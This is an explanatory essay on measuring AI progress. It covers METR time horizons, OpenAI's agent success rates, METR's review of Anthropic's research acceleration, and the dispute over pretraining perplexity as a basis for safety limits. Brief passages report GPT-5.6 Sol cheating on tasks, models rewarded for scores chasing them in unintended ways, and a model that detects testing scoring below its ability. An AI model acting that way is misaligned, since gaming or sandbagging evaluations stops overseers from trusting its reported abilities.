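Agents did much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. The same models do very well on coding benchmarks, so their scores there would not have revealed this pattern.

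OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents' success rates stay at 80% on monitoring jobs and 25% on coding jobs, and monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of jobs while coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from about 31% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished may still contain mistakes that people have to correct.

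Naam uses these data to check the benchmarks at an 80% success rate. He calculates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates for the latest models based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

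The comparison looks different at 50%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the trend in METR's tests. The same curves imply that the 80% time horizon rose only slightly, from about 13 minutes to 16.

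This is a rough calculation from very few numbers, and it can't remove the effect of changes in delegation. But it suggests that Naam is right about reliable work and that METR's trend may still describe how fast agents are improving at jobs they complete about half the time. Reliable work matters more to many employers, since checking work and redoing failures takes time.

The difference in level is also easier to explain at 50%. Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours is at least seven times the October figure for OpenAI's agents. If people who know a project can work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, that could explain the whole gap, but it couldn't explain a gap of 33 or 41 times.

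### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff. thezvi quotes METR's main finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2 times, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

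The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It measures how quickly scores rose, which by itself doesn't show that higher scores have practical effects. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

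METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. This is harder to establish than the acceleration itself, because we can't compare Anthropic with an identical company that did the same research without AI. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. They could be right even if METR is right about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

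Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. That seems right, because developers in an earlier trial took longer with AI but thought they had been faster.

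Even if the 12-fold speedup is accurate, the company as a whole could still be working only about twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast.

Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's output, but only if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

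Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

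METR's independence therefore matters. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. This makes METR's conclusions more credible, but someone who doubts the 80% figure still cannot recalculate it.

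### Relying on a link that nobody can explain

Nobody knows exactly why models that can do longer tasks in METR's tests also do more at work. Employers can still use the connection if they keep checking that it holds. A company might find that the jobs its agents complete 50% of the time are about a seventh as long as the tasks METR reports for the same success rate. If that ratio has held for several models, it is a sensible first guess for the next one.

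The guess could be wrong if developers change how they train models. Training on tasks that a computer can grade might lengthen the time horizon without improving code quality, which human maintainers judge, just as suppressing extra heartbeats failed to prevent deaths. The company's ratio would then be out of date, and its managers would have to check the work to find out.

METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, so a company has reason to check their performance again when it moves them from tidy jobs to messy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would be another reason. METR found the cheating by examining what the model did in each run, which required an understanding of the tasks but no theory of the model's mind.

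Researchers could test several of the remaining explanations fairly easily. To see how much familiarity with a project matters, METR could time contractors and regular staff on the same jobs. OpenAI could give its October agents the tasks its researchers delegated in March. If the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks were still near 46%, easier assignments couldn't explain the rise.

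## Perplexity: the 2026 dispute over a common measure of AI progress

A time horizon depends on a set of tasks, and METR has to find longer ones whenever models become too capable for the existing set. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking AI progress by how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which requires no tasks. He published figures for OpenAI's models and suggested that companies agree on limits to AI development based partly on this measure. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures showing that models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do.

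### From probabilities to perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then test it on text they have held back. At each point they record p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. From these probabilities they calculate

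loss = average of −ln p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the held-back text is "The cat sat on the old mat", and a tester scores the last three words, each of which is one token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| old | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| mat | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The average of the last column is 1.386, so the perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given "old" a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been 0.924 and the perplexity about 2.5. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

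Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so these three tokens take 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits, and a model that predicted them better would need fewer bits. Pachocki therefore calls a pretrained model a compressor.

The text supplies the right answer to every prediction, so nobody has to write questions or agree on an answer key, but the text itself still has to be chosen. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which Pachocki says would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

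### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's post for OpenAI gives a simplified account of how companies build AI. They pretrain a model, then use prompts and further training to bring out abilities it already has. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. If the account is right, new abilities come mainly from pretraining. Pachocki adds that benchmarks stop being informative once models solve them, and that by GPT-4 models had largely solved the ones from GPT-3's time. He expects the loss to stay informative.

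OpenAI publishes the loss, under the name "log-perplexity". The second column converts it, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
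| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further new abilities, which he can't name |

A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He also doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it today. The table therefore records what one company noticed afterwards. It gives some reason to expect more surprises as the loss falls, but no one can use it to work out what to prepare for.

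In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi also doubts that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Many things about AI models improve over time, so it is easy to find two that correlate.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

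According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of text. thezvi thinks Ord's explanation is possible but unlikely.

### A proposed limit, and four weaknesses

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out, and finding a better method might be one milestone to reach before crossing the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

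He lists four weaknesses himself. One is that companies use different training data and test text, so their figures are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 6 bits to store the same sentence, but one divides it into three tokens and the other into six. The first needs 2 bits per token and the second only 1, although they predict the sentence equally well.

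Microsoft got round this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, divided in the same way. The result was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might in future report bits per byte. A byte is a fixed amount of stored text, so the figure wouldn't depend on how a company divides the text, though companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

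Perplexity also doesn't directly measure performance on any task people care about. Hardly anyone needs a machine to guess the next token in OpenAI's code. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers similarly objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. If the test text contains a common mistake, a model has to predict the mistake to get a good score.

The third weakness is that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining. Letting a model write out its reasoning greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. In OpenAI's data, thezvi notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separated them. GPT-5, which came between them, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI.

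Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some tokens are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so no model can reach 0. If the lowest possible loss on this text were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would close about a fifth of the remaining gap, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. If the lowest possible loss were 0.3, the shares would be 12% and 17%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest possible loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

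That expectation is hard to reconcile with his hope that a measure rooted in perplexity could become a shared benchmark for general intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that people in AI often assume intelligence comes in equal steps, and that nobody has shown that it does. A 0.08 drop in loss always saves the same number of bits per token, but by Pachocki's own account it may be a small gain in intelligence at one point on the scale and a large one at another.

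### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Kaplan compared the loss with a measure of what finished models can do, the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It builds on the work by Ho and colleagues and uses item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and in its simplest form the formula is

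expected score = 1/(1 + e^(D − C))

The full version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose model X has been tested only on an old benchmark, model Z only on a new, harder one, and model Y on both.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | – |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | – | 73% |

If the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, X's capability is 0 and Y's is 2. Y's score of 27% on the new benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3, and Z's 73% puts Z's capability at 4. The method lets researchers compare a new model with one from years ago that would have scored nearly zero on today's tests.

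Every estimate above the join depends on Y. If Y's training data had included the old benchmark's answers and Y's real capability was only 1, the new benchmark's difficulty and Z's capability would each be overestimated by 1. When many models connect the benchmarks, one such error matters much less.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores in Kaplan's reply come from this version. *Epoch AI*, a page in an online digest of Anthropic's reports, says Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal and public data.

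### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
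|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but only third on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose by a smaller amount, from 130 to 133 to 140.

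A limit on loss alone could therefore stop the wrong model. An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

The measures don't always disagree. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a model Anthropic finished in November but hasn't released improved markedly on both.

Kaplan would combine several safeguards. Developers would run benchmarks such as the index on finished models, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and a company would wait before using a new model to build the next one.

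### When two measures disagree

Unlike mercury and alcohol thermometers, loss and the index can rank two things in opposite orders, as they do with GPT-4.5 and o3. No theory of intelligence establishes which order is right, so it is unclear whether anyone can say which model was the advance.

People can explain this conflict without a theory of intelligence, because they know how the two measures work and how the models' training differed. The loss describes a model after pretraining, and the index describes it after all its training. o3 had extensive reinforcement learning that GPT-4.5 did not, so the figures are compatible. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, and o3 was better at the tasks in the benchmarks, which makes o3 the better choice for such tasks.

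The same table also contains some evidence for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, so they make a fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher on the index. One pair of models proves little, but loss may well be a good guide to progress when the later stages of training stay about the same.

The date at which progress sped up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four capability measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, show strong evidence of acceleration. OpenAI's loss fell slowly throughout that period and began to fall faster nearly two years later.

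An account of the instruments can't settle the remaining disagreement over whether reinforcement learning can create surprising new abilities. Pachocki thinks these abilities come mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning brings them out. If reinforcement learning can also create them, a limit on pretraining would not address an important source of danger. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the question is roughly whether the model could already do the task with a suitable prompt before reinforcement learning.

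A company such as OpenAI could test Pachocki's explanation without a theory of mind. It could give the same reinforcement learning to two pretrained models, one with a loss of about 0.90 and the other about 0.76, and then set both the same open mathematics problems. If only the model with the lower loss solved any, the explanation would look much stronger, though the models might differ in other ways too. If both solved them, the difference in loss would not have mattered.

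### Goodhart's law

Even a reliable connection between loss and ability might break down once a limit is imposed. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Economists had found a fairly stable relationship between how much money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The authorities tried to use it to manage the money supply in the early 1970s, after loosening controls on bank lending. Banks competed for deposits in new ways, and the relationship failed. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

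IT之家 reports that Kaplan applied this law to pretraining loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he said developers can alter the figure by changing how they organise the training or format the test.

A company that advertises a benchmark score wants the score to look good, so it may train on similar questions. A limit on loss would create the opposite incentive, to make a model look worse at predicting text than it is. A company could, for example, test the model on short extracts, because predictions are usually worse with less preceding text. It could also stop pretraining just above the limit and call the rest of the training something else. Pachocki himself says that technical progress can blur the distinction between the stages of training.

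Companies could also weaken the limit while honestly obeying it. They would have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to chase them in ways nobody intended. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which might make the next model a larger jump.

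Rules based on the scale of training show how a regularity can weaken even when no one cheats. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws in several countries assumed that larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Some lawmakers had set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than this in a training run, including some that were the most capable of their time.

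### Koopmans and Vining

The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a deeper version of this criticism in 1947 in *Measurement without Theory*, his review of *Measuring Business Cycles* by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell. Burns and Mitchell had studied booms and recessions by collecting long runs of figures, such as pig-iron production and railway share prices. They divided each cycle into nine stages and averaged the figures for each stage. They tried to do this without committing to any theory of why economies rise and fall.

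Koopmans objected that nobody can choose which figures to collect without some idea of what matters. He also argued that a government couldn't learn from averages of past cycles what would happen if it intervened. The patterns came from decisions by consumers and businesses, who might decide differently under a new policy. To predict the result, economists needed a theory of how people make those decisions.

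Koopmans accepted that regularities can be found before there is a theory to explain them. Kepler described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. But Koopmans thought economists had less excuse than Kepler for stopping at description, because they already knew something about why people buy, save and invest.

Rutledge Vining defended Burns and Mitchell against Koopmans in 1949, arguing that statistical methods for testing a theory are of little help in finding one, and that researchers have to explore a subject before they know which theories are worth testing. Koopmans wanted researchers to start from a theory of individual decisions, but economists hadn't established that this theory explained business cycles. Vining thought that insisting on it would narrow research too early, and that an economy might have regularities nobody could work out from the behaviour of individuals.

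The history of perplexity supports Vining on discovery. OpenAI tracked the loss for years and noticed new abilities as it fell, although no theory had predicted which ones would appear or when. If OpenAI had waited for a theory of intelligence before measuring anything, it would have missed the pattern and had less reason to expect more surprises. Kaplan, who rejects the loss as the sole basis for a limit, still finds it useful for forecasting.

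Koopmans has the stronger argument once companies turn the pattern into a rule. Pachocki's figures come from developers who were trying to lower the loss and had no reason to hide their success. We can't tell from those figures what we could learn from the loss of a model whose developer had to keep it above 0.7. GPT-4o and o3 had already shown that a company can make a large capability gain while the loss hardly changes.

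But the theory the rule needs is mostly about developers. It has to explain what else they can do to improve a model, what each method costs and how they would respond to a limit. People understand companies' incentives far better than they understand minds, so this part of Koopmans's demand is realistic. A theory of which abilities a model has at a given loss would be much harder to produce.

The criticism applies to Kaplan's index too. If a limit depended on benchmark scores, a company could train its models to do badly on those benchmarks, or a model that detected that it was being tested might score below its ability without being trained to. Auditors inside the company would have a better chance of noticing, because they could look at how the company trained the model and what staff were using it for.
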